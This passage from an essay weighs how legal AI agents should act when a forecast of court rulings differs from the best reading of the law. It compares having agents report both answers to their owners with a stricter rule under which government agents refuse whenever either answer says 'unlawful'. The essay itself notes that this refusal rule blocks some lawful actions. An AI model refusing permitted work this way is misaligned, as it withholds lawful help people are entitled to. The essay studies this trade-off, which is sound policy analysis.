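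That answer is more useful for deciding what the law permits than for advising a client. A worker who sued because of it would probably lose, since she would face real judges who had seen the forecast. The 60 per cent figure will also become harder to estimate as forecasts spread. Developers would need recent rulings by judges who had not seen a forecast, and even those judges might be following precedents that earlier forecasts had influenced. The parties may also have seen a forecast and changed their evidence or dropped the case in response.

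The agent could instead work out both answers and tell its owner when they differ. A landlord's agent might report that a court would probably strike down the renewal fee, but that the better reading of the statute allows it. If owners then decide to charge the fee in 5 per cent of the 10,000 cases a year in the earlier example, the chance of a binding ruling within five years is about 22 per cent, compared with zero if the agents had all refused. Lawyers could also use the disagreement to see where a test case might be worth bringing.

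Its weakness is that the agent still needs an instruction for when the owner doesn't reply. Owners who get dozens of these reports a week will probably stop reading them and accept whatever the agent suggests. Some will refuse to go ahead because a written warning could look bad in court. An official who wants to do something unlawful could pick whichever of the two answers allowed it.

Under a stricter rule, government agents would refuse whenever either answer is "unlawful". This would block some lawful actions and leave fewer cases that could correct a mistaken forecast, so the rule makes most sense where a wrong decision would do lasting harm. Unlawful detention does such harm because an agency can't give back the months someone has spent detained, whereas a landlord can refund $50 if a court later bans the fee.
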